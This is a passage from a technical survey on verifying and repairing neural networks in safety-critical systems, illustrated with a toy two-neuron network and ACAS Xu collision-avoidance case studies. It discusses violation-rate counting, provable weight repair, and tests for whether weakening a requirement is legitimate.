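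Asking the fourth question resolved the 35 ACAS Xu violations, but explaining one counterexample does not prove the property. Verifiers normally stop at the first counterexample they find, and the next one may have a different cause, so the table includes another verifier run after every correction.

### From one counterexample to a region

If the violation at (1, 1) is real, an engineer will want to know whether the network fails only there or over a large area. In a ReLU network, the engineer can start by checking which neurons are active. At the nearby counterexample (0.9, 1), the second neuron is inactive. It is inactive wherever x₁ ≤ x₂, and y = x₁ + x₂ in that region. The property therefore fails there when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). On the other side of the diagonal, y = 2x₂, so the property fails when x₂ > 0.75, which is a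 smaller triangle with corners at (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0.75) and (1, 1). The triangles cover 1/16 and 1/32 of the square, or 9.375% together.

A large network has far too many combinations of phases for this, so some tools group inputs by only a few neurons. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) runs a network on many examples and records the values of the neurons in one of its last layers. It then trains a decision tree to predict from these values whether the network's answer is right. Each path through the tree describes a group of inputs that the network treats alike. For a classifier of handwritten digits, one path described a group of misclassified images. On new images, the network misclassified 80% of those that matched this path, but the path caught only 30% of all mistakes.

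For groups where the network behaves well, Prophecy can use Marabou to search for a proof. It first tries the whole box around the group's examples. If that fails, it fixes the values in the chosen layer to those of one example. If that fails too, it also fixes the input. This last attempt always succeeds, but its proof covers only a single input.

### Measuring how much of the input set fails

A network that fails on a tiny part of the input set gets the same verdict, "violated", as one that fails on most of it. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in the set that break the property, measured by volume when the inputs are continuous.

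Their exact method puts two questions to a complete verifier for each box of inputs. Does any input in the box break the property, and does any input satisfy it? If one answer is no, the box is settled. Otherwise the method cuts the box in half and repeats the questions. The table shows the two-neuron example, with each round halving both sides of every undecided box. (It ignores edges, which have no area.)

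| Round | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Violated share lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% and 25% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% and 12.5% |
| 3 | 89.06% | 7.81% | 3.13% | 7.81% and 10.94% |
| 4 | 89.84% | 8.59% | 1.56% | 8.59% and 10.16% |

The limits get closer and closer to 9.375%, but some boxes always remain undecided because the edge of the violated region runs diagonally through them. Marzari and colleagues avoid splitting boxes endlessly by counting points on a fine grid, such as all the numbers a computer can represent.

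Vidot uses bounds of this kind for the monotonicity property of the Airbus braking-distance network. The method returns a lower and an upper bound on the "non-monotonic space coverage", which is the volume of the input space where the property fails. The upper bound is the useful one for a safety argument because it also includes the volume that the analysis could not settle.

Exact counting soon becomes too slow. Marzari and colleagues proved that it is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. Their approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly splits the input set so that about half of the sampled violations fall on each side, then keeps one side at random. When the remaining piece is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly, scales the result up, and lowers it by a safety margin. This gives a lower bound on the violation rate that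 holds with a known probability, but it doesn't show where the violations are.

#### ε-ProVe

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses random samples instead of a verifier to find the regions themselves. Its method, ε-ProVe, draws n inputs from a box and lists the box as safe if they all satisfy the property, or unsafe if they all break it. It keeps halving mixed boxes, down to a minimum width ε, and leaves any that are still mixed at that size off the safe list.

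The guarantee holds because, if less than a fraction R of a box is safe, each sample satisfies the property with a probability below R, and all n samples do so with a probability below Rⁿ. The experiments used R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, which makes Rⁿ about 0.00000002. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of listing any box that is more than 0.5% unsafe is well below 0.1%.

That still allows a small fraction of inputs to break the property. If one input in 10,000 does, all 3,500 samples will miss the violations about 70% of the time, and ε-ProVe will list the box as safe. This is consistent with the guarantee, but it doesn't prove that every input in the box satisfies the property.

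In exchange, ε-ProVe is much faster than exact counting. For two small networks with two inputs each, exact counting took over three hours per network, while ε-ProVe found 98 to 99% of the safe area in less than half a second. For one ACAS Xu network that violates property 2, a million random samples suggested that the violations take up about 0.75% of the property's input set. In 27 seconds, ε-ProVe listed 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.5% of the set. The remaining 2.5% is about three times as large as the violated part because the boxes don't fit closely around its edges.

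*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) turns the statistical result into a proof by checking every "safe" box with Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the box moves to the unsafe list. The boxes that pass form a certified region. Regular halving produces too many boxes when there are many inputs, so *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised decision trees to propose regions and refines them by further sampling, which again gives a statistical guarantee.

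These shares equal the probability of a failure in use only if every input in the set is equally likely. If the inputs of the two-neuron network cluster around (1, 1), it may fail most of the time even though its violation rate is 9.375%.

### Retraining

The obvious way to fix a real violation is to add the counterexample to the training data with the correct output and retrain the model, but this doesn't guarantee a repair. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) points out that the new network may be wrong even on the added inputs. Retraining also needs the original data, which may be private or lost.

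Fine-tuning is quicker because it continues training on a small set that contains the counterexamples, but the network can lose what it learned before. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this on a digit classifier that got 96.5% of clear images right but only 19.5% of foggy ones. With one learning rate, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clear images by 31 to 56 percentage points in the runs that finished. With another, it lowered that accuracy by only 3 to 8 points and raised accuracy on foggy images by as much as 60 points. The paper's own method, provable repair, never gained more than 46 points on the foggy images. Well-tuned fine-tuning can therefore achieve higher average accuracy, but an engineer has to find the right settings first and still has no proof for any set of inputs.

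*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a way to train a safety certificate, a neural network meant to prove that a controller keeps its system out of danger. Enumeration finds the regions where the certificate fails its conditions, and training then concentrates on these regions rather than on the isolated points that a counterexample search usually returns. The enumeration is approximate and only guides the training, so the finished certificate still has to pass formal verification.

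#### Training for verifiability

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training uses the output for each example, whereas certified training computes limits on the output over a whole set of inputs, often by interval arithmetic. It adjusts the weights until even the worst value within those limits is acceptable. In the two-neuron example, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2 for y. Certified training would lower this limit, and once it reached 1.5, the same calculation would prove the property.

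*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) similarly uses interval bounds to repair an existing network that discriminates between individuals. The bounds cover a set of inputs around a sample, whereas earlier fairness repairs relied only on the data points.

Certified training guarantees nothing about sets of inputs it did not use, so a verifier still has to check the finished network. Certified training can also make a network less accurate, because the limits it uses are wider than the real range of outputs, so it penalises some networks that already satisfy the property. Kaulen's image classifiers, for example, were easy to verify but often wrong.

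### Solving for new weights

Provable repair treats the weights as unknowns and the property as a set of conditions on them. Suppose that only the last layer of the two-neuron network may change. Its output is

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b,

where w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b = 0 at present. At the input (1, 1), h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so the property becomes 2w₁ + b ≤ 1.5. This is a linear inequality, and a linear program can find the smallest change that satisfies it. If "smallest" means the smallest total change, the answer is to lower w₁ from 1 to 0.75.

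This calculation guarantees the property only at the point it used. If the verifier had returned (0.9, 0.9), the same method would have lowered w₁ only to about 0.83, and (1, 1) would still give 1.67.

Four inequalities, one for each corner, are enough to make the repair cover the whole square. The phases of the two neurons depend only on the first layer, which is unchanged, so the output is still linear on each side of the diagonal. A linear function on a triangle is highest at a corner, so an upper limit that holds at the four corners holds everywhere in the square. Here the inequalities again lead to w₁ = 0.75.

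Changing an earlier layer is harder, because its weights also determine where later ReLUs switch. Finding a repair is then NP-hard even if only one layer may change. Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool PRDNN avoids this by using two copies of the network. The first copy determines which neurons are active, and the second computes the values. Only the second copy's weights change, so the repair doesn't switch any ReLUs, and the output depends linearly on the weights of any one layer. A linear program then either finds the smallest repair for that layer or proves that the layer has none.

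#### What PRDNN achieved on ACAS Xu

In one test, Sotoudeh and Thakur used PRDNN on the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8, which allows only "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn in the situation it covers. PRDNN needs the network's linear regions, and the available method could compute them only in one or two dimensions, so they repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input set. A linear program also cannot express "or", so at each corner of a linear region they required whichever of the two permitted advisories already had the better score, which made the property stricter than the original. They found a repair only for the last layer.

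| | Fine-tuning | Provable repair |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the sample taken from the slices (3 before) | 181 | 0 |
| Property guaranteed on the ten slices | no | yes |
| Other counterexamples still wrong, of 5,466 | 216 | 290 |
| Correct points that became wrong, of 5,466 | 650 | 0 |
| Time | stopped after 78 minutes | 21 seconds |

The provable repair clearly did better, but the network still violates property 8. The guarantee holds only on ten flat slices, which have no volume in a five-dimensional set, so it covers almost none of the inputs that matter. Outside the slices, Sotoudeh and Thakur measured most of the improvement on sampled points but did not prove it.

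On an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, PRDNN corrected the classifications of between 100 and 752 photographs of a kind that such networks often get wrong. Repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with 8 to 15 for fine-tuning. With all 752 photographs, two of the ten layers had no repair.

#### Later methods

PRDNN produces an unusual network made of two linked copies, whereas APRNN, a tool by Tao and colleagues, keeps the original structure. It changes the weights of one layer and the constants added in that layer and the later ones. It also requires each neuron to keep the same phase at all corners of a region. This makes the network linear there, so checking the corners is enough to guarantee the repair across the whole region, in any number of dimensions. But the phase requirement can rule out every solution even when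 some other repair exists, and the number of corners grows quickly with the number of inputs. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, and a box around an image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴.

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) avoids listing corners by computing linear bounds on the output, much as a verifier does, but with the new weights left as unknowns. A linear program then searches for weights that let the bounds prove the property. Tao and Thakur used this method to make image and text classifiers locally robust. Their *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends it to requirements on gradients, such as Airbus's monotonicity requirement. Gradients describe how the output responds to small changes in the input.

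Repair of whole regions has improved a good deal. The method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) repaired all 36 violations of safety properties in its test, while the best earlier method repaired 8. For large image models, guarantees still tend to cover only lists of images. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, guarantees the correct class for every image in the repair set, but not for a new photograph of the same object.

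Another way to limit the damage is to add structure that acts only where the network fails. In the two-neuron example, an extra neuron could turn the output into y − ReLU(y − 1.5), which caps the output at 1.5 and leaves lower outputs unchanged. If a property concerns only some inputs, the added structure must affect only those inputs. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) describes a method that does this for individual linear regions. An output that satisfies the property may still be wrong, and nothing in the example shows that 1.5 is the right answer at (1, 1).

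Some researchers give up the proof to handle more kinds of network and defect. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each neuron contributes to a fault and then adjust the suspicious ones by evolutionary search. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2%. They judge success by failure rates on test sets, so the repaired network may still fail on inputs outside those sets. To locate a backdoor, they also compare the faulty network with a clean one, which an engineer may not have.

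#### Repairing a proof about the closed loop

The methods so far repair properties of single outputs. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, deal with a controller whose safety proof no longer holds because a new obstacle has appeared. The proof rests on a barrier certificate, a function B that is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state. It must also satisfy

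B(next state) ≤ λ·B(current state), with λ between 0 and 1,

at every state that is not unsafe. If B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 after the next step, and so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and first use linear programming to try to repair only the certificate inside it. If that fails, they adjust the controller and the certificate together, and if that fails too, they retrain both within the box. They then verify the new certificate, including the steps where the system enters or leaves the box. This method restored the proof for all five new obstacles in four simulated tasks, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The average reward, which measures how well the controller does its job, fell by 16.2%.

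### Why the repaired model needs another verification

A repair can break a property that held before. In the two-neuron network, the output y was never negative before the repair. With w₁ lowered to 0.75, the input (1, 0) gives −0.25. The repair removes a violation on 9.4% of the inputs but makes y negative wherever x₂ is less than a seventh of x₁, which is 7.1% of the inputs.

Including both properties in the linear program prevents this. The smallest total change is then to set w₁ to 0.75 and w₂ to −0.75, which reduces every output by a quarter. Both properties now hold on the whole square, but this small change to the weights alters the network's output almost everywhere, including on the 90.6% of inputs where nothing was wrong.

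Engineers therefore have to check every property again, along with the network's ordinary accuracy. For example, the repaired ACAS Xu network must also satisfy properties 1 to 4, and the earlier results for them no longer apply. The best verifiers can recheck the properties of a network this size in minutes.

Rounding is another reason. The solution to a linear program often lies exactly on the limit, and here the repaired network gives exactly 1.5 at (1, 1). If the installed program rounds w₁ up slightly, the violation returns. Requiring y ≤ 1.49 in the repair would leave some margin.

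Wurm showed in 2026 that rounding also changes the mathematical problem of repair, which is to decide whether changing at most k parameters can make a property hold for every input in a set. If the new parameters must come from a finite grid, like the rounded numbers in a computer, the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Roughly, a computer could solve it quickly if it could guess the right repair and had a perfect verifier to check the guess. If the parameters can be any real numbers, Wurm places the problem in the class ∃∀ℝ, because the unknown weights multiply one another from layer to layer, which makes the conditions nonlinear.

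These results are upper limits on the difficulty of repair. Wurm conjectures that repair is as hard as any problem in the two classes but has not proved it. Whether or not the conjecture is true, only a check of the final, rounded network can show whether the repair survived, because repair tools usually search over real numbers and round afterwards, which means they solve a different problem from repairing the rounded network.

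### When repair is enough

Repair is enough if the repaired network still does its job well enough and the verifier proves every property over the full input sets, using the network exactly as it will run. This is realistic for small networks with few inputs, especially when a trusted table or formula gives the correct outputs.

If some inputs still violate the requirement after a repair, engineers can try another round that includes the remaining counterexamples, such as the 290 in the ACAS Xu test. But every round adds conditions, and eventually the linear program may have no solution, or the solution may reduce accuracy too much. The problem is worse for camera images, because a repair covers only listed images or small neighbourhoods, and nobody knows how large the remaining violated region is.

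If a network has few inputs, engineers can at least locate the region where it violates the property. They can list candidate safe boxes with ε-ProVe, use Marabou to prove the property for each one, and treat the rest of the input set as violating the property. For the ACAS Xu network that fails property 2, the rest would be at least 2.5% of the property's input set, and most of that portion is probably harmless.

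## When a requirement may be revised

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable, which amounts to revising the requirement instead of the networks. Engineers often have good reason to do this, because they write a component's requirement early in a project as an estimate of what the whole system will need from it, and the estimate can be wrong. But anyone can turn a failed check into a pass by weakening the requirement enough, so a revision needs its own test.

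### Four revisions and one test

Suppose the output y of the two-neuron network sets the pressure in a pipe that bursts above 1.5. The system's safety requirement is that the pipe never bursts. The network's requirement is y ≤ 1.5 for all x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The network violates this requirement because the input (1, 1) gives y = 2. Engineers can revise such a requirement in four ways.

| Revision | What the network then satisfies | What the rest of the system must now do |
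|---|---|---|
| Narrow the input domain | y ≤ 1.5 whenever x₂ ≤ 0.75 | Keep x₂ at or below 0.75 |
| Loosen the output bound | y ≤ 2 for all inputs | Withstand a pressure of 2 |
| Replace "always" with a probability | y ≤ 1.5 with probability 90.6%, if all inputs are equally likely | Stay safe when the pipe bursts in the other 9.4% of cases |
| Derive a new requirement from system safety | Nothing new: the pipe's limit is fixed, so the result is y ≤ 1.5 again | – |

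A revision is legitimate if the revised requirement, the other components and the stated assumptions together still imply the system's safety requirement.

The first row is easy to prove. The network's output never exceeds 2x₂, so it is at most 1.5 when x₂ ≤ 0.75. But the revision does not change the network, and the input (1, 1) still bursts the pipe. The revision passes the test only if some other component keeps x₂ in range. It also excludes a quarter of the input square, although the violations fill only 9.4% of the square. Allowing every input with x₂ ≤ 0.75 or x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 would exclude only the violations, but the component that enforces this limit would have to measure both inputs.

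The test has a loophole, because false assumptions can imply anything. If engineers assume that x₂ never exceeds 0.75 but the plant regularly runs at 0.9, the pipe can burst even though the implication is valid. So they need evidence for each assumption as well as a proof of the implication.

### Boxes and hulls

Narrowing the domain creates no new duty if the excluded inputs can never occur. Domains often contain such inputs, because engineers usually describe the operating domain as a box, with one range for each input. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a 2026 talk about work at Collins Aerospace, Liu says engineers commonly take these ranges from the training data. A box lets each input vary independently, but sensor readings from the same aircraft are often strongly correlated. The verifier may then return a counterexample that combines, say,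 the air pressure at sea level with the temperature at 35,000 feet.

Liu proposes replacing the box with a convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the data points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Linear inequalities describe a hull exactly, so leading verifiers can use it directly. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are shares of the same total and that the recorded data include (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The box is the whole square, where y can be 2, but the hull is only the triangle with those points as corners, where y is at most 1, so the property holds.

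A hull can still include impossible inputs. If an intruder always first appears on a circle around the ownship, at the edge of sensor range, the hull of those positions is nearly the whole disc, including the centre, where the two aircraft have already collided. This error is conservative because the verifier checks more inputs than it needs to.

The more dangerous error is leaving out inputs that do occur, and a hull fitted to data leaves out everything more extreme than the data. If engineers have 999 independent measurements of one input, the next measurement has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being a new highest or lowest value. With ten independent inputs, about 2% of new situations fall outside the box of observed ranges. The hull lies inside that box, so it misses at least as many. Real inputs are correlated, which changes the figure, but a data set is still likely to lack examples of rare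 weather and failing sensors.

The hull also doesn't show how much data lies inside it. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes two properties that EASA wants engineers to demonstrate in their data. The data should be complete, meaning that they span the combinations in the operating domain, and representative, meaning that they follow the expected distribution. A hull is a poor measure of either because adding a sample inside it doesn't change it. Hulls also scale badly to many inputs.

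Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the domain from the individual data points instead. Each point xᵢ gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. They combine these into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))·(1 − α₂(x))·…

and count x as part of the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Two data points that each contribute 0.5 give 0.75 together. Where engineers know that a condition lies outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby bells until the condition falls below the threshold. The resulting domain can have bends and holes, unlike a hull. Its boundary is curved, though, so a verifier that accepts only linear constraints would have to enclose it in boxes or other flat-sided pieces. It also still depends on the data, and a condition far from every recorded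 point stays outside.

### Looser bounds and probabilities

If engineers loosen an output bound, the rest of the system has to compensate. Suppose a network that estimates braking distance may be wrong by at most 40 metres, but engineers can prove only that its error stays below 60 metres. They could accept the 60-metre bound if the landing rules require a runway 20 metres longer. The region-by-region proofs from Collins that MathWorks describes can provide such a bound.

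Replacing "always" with a probability may be less of a concession than it sounds, because safety requirements for whole systems are often probabilities already. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from aviation, where a catastrophic failure must have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Suppose an aircraft depends on the network once every 1,000 hours and every violation is catastrophic. The network must then fail in fewer than one in a million of those cases. ε-ProVe's guarantee that each listed box is at least 99.5% safe would be far too weak here, because it allows 5,000 failures in a million.

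Such a probability depends on how often each input occurs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that the output is safe for a given distribution of inputs. The method samples inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, uses regression trees to divide the input space, and refines the most likely undecided regions first. The limits hold only for the distribution that the engineers supply. If the likelihood of each of the two-neuron network's inputs is proportional to its value, so that 0.8 is twice as likely as 0.4, the network's output exceeds 1.5 in 26.8% of cases instead of 9.4%.

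### Checking the closed loop

Suppose the two-neuron network controls a small robot instead of a pipe. Its output y is the robot's speed, x₂ is the distance to a wall, and the robot can stop in time if y ≤ 2x₂. If an engineer set a general speed limit of y ≤ 1.5, the network would violate it at the input (1, 1), where its speed of 2 is safe. A network that always output 1.5 would satisfy the limit but hit the wall from a distance of 0.5, where the safe speed is at most 1. The limit is too strict far from the wall and too lax close to it. The requirement derived from the system is y ≤ 2x₂, which the two-neuron network satisfies everywhere.

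In real systems, the derivation is rarely this short. Clavière and colleagues argue that engineers usually can't break a system's safety requirement down into a complete requirement for a network, because they have only a set of examples of what the network should do. The researchers therefore analysed the closed loop directly.

Their method, reachability analysis, follows sets of states through time. It starts with a small box of positions and headings and computes boxes guaranteed to contain every state the two aircraft can reach within the next second. Bound propagation then finds every advisory the networks might issue from there, and each possible advisory leads to its own box. If no box ever touches the collision zone, the system is safe for every starting state in the original box. With five advisories, one box could turn into 5²⁰ boxes (about 95 trillion) over a 20-second encounter.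 Clavière and colleagues avoided this by merging nearby boxes with the same advisory, so they never carried more than five from one second to the next. Merging keeps the result sound but makes it less precise.

They applied this to the ACAS Xu networks for two aircraft at the same altitude. The intruder appears 8,000 feet away and flies in a straight line at 600 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 700. They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 boxes and split the boxes they could not prove safe. After 12 days, they had proved that no collision occurs from 90.3% of the starting states, and the rest remained undecided. Intruders approaching from the left or right were the hardest cases, with only about 75% proved. The closed loop was easier to prove safe for an intruder straight ahead, as in property 3.

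#### A harmless violation

Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, checked both the networks and the closed loop of a related system for small drones. They first tested local robustness in regions where the system's lookup table gives the same advisory throughout. All 45 networks they tested had counterexamples. The median network was robust in 99.66% of the tested volume, but the worst was robust in only 67%.

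Irfan and colleagues then divided the possible states into 6.9 million cells, which was too coarse to settle the question. With 34.6 million cells, they proved that the drone never has a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet of the intruder at the same altitude. The robustness violations are therefore harmless if, as the proof assumes, both aircraft keep fixed speeds, the intruder flies straight and the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. The researchers also allowed both aircraft's turn rates to vary slightly and recomputed the guaranteed separation.

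| Deviation in turn rate | Guaranteed separation, networks | Guaranteed separation, lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| 0.1 degrees per second | 819 ft | 410 ft |
| 0.2 degrees per second | 475 ft | 280 ft |

The proof no longer works when the turn rate deviates by 0.2 degrees per second, which is small for a drone in wind. The cause may be a coarse analysis rather than the networks. For encounters that begin at the same altitude, the guaranteed separation was still 820 feet at 0.5 degrees per second. Anyone who drops the robustness requirement because of this proof must show that the real aircraft stay within the assumed turn rates and speeds.

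#### Proved properties that are not enough

Bak and Tran instead traced flights backwards from every possible collision. They rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid so that they could run the ACAS Xu networks on every relevant grid point rather than reason about neurons. They stepped back one second at a time to see whether each flight could have begun outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. They then refined the grid until they found collisions that also happen without rounding. These collisions occur even with perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately and an intruder that flies straight, so proving properties 3 and 4 did not make the aircraft safe.

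Bak and Tran also revised the requirement. They assumed a narrower range of speeds for the ownship and proved the rounded system safe within it. To rely on this proof, engineers would have to keep the aircraft within that range and install the rounding step in front of the networks, because the proof does not cover the networks without it.

### Deriving the network's requirement from a safety proof

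The analysis by Clavière and colleagues covers 20 seconds, but a car's cruise control must stay safe however long the journey is. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) get a guarantee with no time limit from a property about single outputs. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts with a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state. Engineers first prove, without any network, that a controller that takes only permitted actions stays safe forever. VerSAILLE then turns the envelope into a property of the network.

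In a simplified version of their cruise-control example, a car is closing in on the car ahead at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes one decision per second. If it brakes now, it needs 10 metres to stop closing in. If it first accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for a second, the gap shrinks by 11 metres and the car is then closing in at 12 metres per second, so it needs another 14.4 metres to stop closing in. The envelope therefore permits this acceleration only if the gap is more than 25.4 metres. The property requires the network to choose a permitted action in every state where braking can still prevent a collision. Every permitted action leads to another such state, so the car remains safe after any number of decisions. Within the envelope, the network can optimise comfort or fuel use.

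This is the most rigorous form of the fourth revision, because the legitimacy test is now a theorem. If the envelope is proved safe and a sound verifier proves the derived property, the system containing the network is safe for unlimited time.

The derived property is usually nonlinear. Braking distance, for instance, grows with the square of the speed. Ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight pieces and give the resulting linear problem to an existing verifier. When the verifier finds a counterexample, they check the surrounding region against the exact curve, which is feasible because a ReLU network is linear there. In their aviation example, their method needed 19,000 queries, while rewriting the property for a verifier in the obvious way could have produced 39 trillion.

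That example is a set of networks for vertical collision avoidance, with 270 ReLUs each. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks for intruders in level flight. They proved two safe and listed every region with counterexamples in the other six, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. Some of these counterexamples lead to a collision, but others may not, because an envelope can forbid harmless actions. In one dangerous case, the system advises a climb and then a descent, and six seconds after the change the two aircraft come dangerously close. The two proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and both networks fail for some intruders that are climbing or descending.

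VerSAILLE needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe. Control engineers have derived such envelopes for cars and aircraft, but no comparable envelope exists for reading a camera image.

### How far closed-loop tools reach

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), from a yearly comparison of closed-loop tools, shows how much of this is routine. Four tools attempted 12 tasks, such as steering a simulated robot around an obstacle. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the longest task covers 40 seconds. For a cruise controller that must avoid a collision for five seconds after the car ahead brakes, every tool found a proof in under four seconds. All 12 tasks came from the previous year, and the returning tools solved essentially the same ones as before, though one tool had become much faster.

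Some of the proofs hold only for a smaller set of starting states than the task asked for. The table compares the two sets.

| Task and tool | Change to the starting set | Share of the original volume |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, JuliaReach | six ranges cut from ±0.4 to ±0.004 | one trillionth |
| Spacecraft docking, JuliaReach | two speed ranges halved | 25% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart, CORA | four ranges cut to 40% of their width | 2.6% |

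Each of these narrowed domains would need something to guarantee that the system starts inside the smaller set. For the quadrotor, the revision was unnecessary, because CORA proved the task for the full starting set in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes. JuliaReach's difficulty therefore came from the tool, not the controller. When the verdict is "unknown", trying another verifier is preferable to giving up part of the domain. Docking remains unsolved for the full set. Its speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other spacecraft, and none of the tools handles this well.

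Changing an assumption can also reverse a verification result. The tool immrax models the network as reacting continuously, whereas the tasks specify that it acts at fixed intervals. A pendulum controller that acts every 0.05 seconds passed with the three other tools but failed when it was modeled as reacting continuously.

### Letting a program weaken the requirement

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, have a program revise requirements automatically while the system runs. They write the requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. Their standard example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Running the pump in methane could cause an explosion, so the controller has two guarantees to meet:

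always (high water → pump on at the next step)

always (methane → pump off at the next step)

A specification may assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, its two guarantees contradict each other, so no controller can meet both.

When this happens, the program first weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just occurred. It then checks whether any controller could still meet all the guarantees. If not, it weakens a guarantee as well. In the mine, the first guarantee becomes

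always (high water and no methane → pump on at the next step).

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the revised specification always allows the observed event, that some controller can meet it, and that no assumption or guarantee becomes stricter. These results are useful, but they do not establish that a revision is legitimate. The program could have weakened the second guarantee instead, so that the pump has to stay off only if there is methane and no high water. That revision would satisfy the same theorem, but the pump would run in methane when the water is high. Choosing between the two revisions requires knowing that an explosion is worse than a flood.

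The mine can now flood while methane is present. To rule out a permanent flood, Georgescu and colleagues required that high water always clears eventually. No controller can guarantee this if the methane never goes away, so they added the assumption that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. In a real mine, this assumption would need support, for example from the ventilation system. In their experiments, the adaptive system met its guarantees every time, but these were the repaired guarantees, which permit the pump to stay off in a flooding mine.

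### Fitting the requirement to the model

The legitimacy test limits how far engineers can weaken a requirement just to make a failed model pass, because the system's safety requirement stays fixed while the component's requirement changes. But they can still add an assumption that happens to exclude every counterexample, so each assumption needs a justification that would be just as good if the model had passed.

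One way to check a revision is to write its justification without mentioning the model. "The two shares never add up to more than 1" passes this check because it describes the application and would be true whatever network was used. Limiting x₂ to 0.75 because the network fails above that value does not pass, since the failure gives no reason to think that x₂ will stay below 0.75. Engineers may still choose that limit, but then a component has to enforce it.

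The *LEVIS* framework (2025) searches for large input regions in which a network has no counterexamples. These regions show where the network can be trusted, but not where the system will operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) instead defines the operating domain by the conditions under which the model must work. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) derives the domain's limits from physical constraints and dependencies between its parameters. Finding a counterexample doesn't change the conditions under which the model must work, the physical constraints or the dependencies.

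A hull fitted to the training data is not fully independent of the network, because it leaves out the regions where the network had little training and tends to fail. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev suspected in 2023 that Boeing's collision-avoidance network failed in situations that its training had rarely reached. A hull around the training data might have excluded these situations and let the network pass verification despite the failures. Engineers can reduce this risk by fitting the hull to separately collected data and adding any extreme conditions that experts consider possible.

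The independent source for the requirement on the output is the hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong in the system, how serious it would be and what could cause it. If they do this before verification, they already know when a check fails that an explosion is worse than a flood, or how much pressure the pipe can take. The failure may prompt them to revisit a requirement, but the hazard analysis determines how far they may weaken it.

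The order matters even more when the revised requirement is a probability that engineers estimate from samples. A proof of a revised property remains valid no matter how many other versions they tried first, but an inadequate model can pass a statistical test with 95% confidence up to 5% of the time. After 14 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false pass can exceed one half. Engineers should therefore set the acceptable probability and the number of samples before they see any results.

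## Switching to a fallback where the model fails

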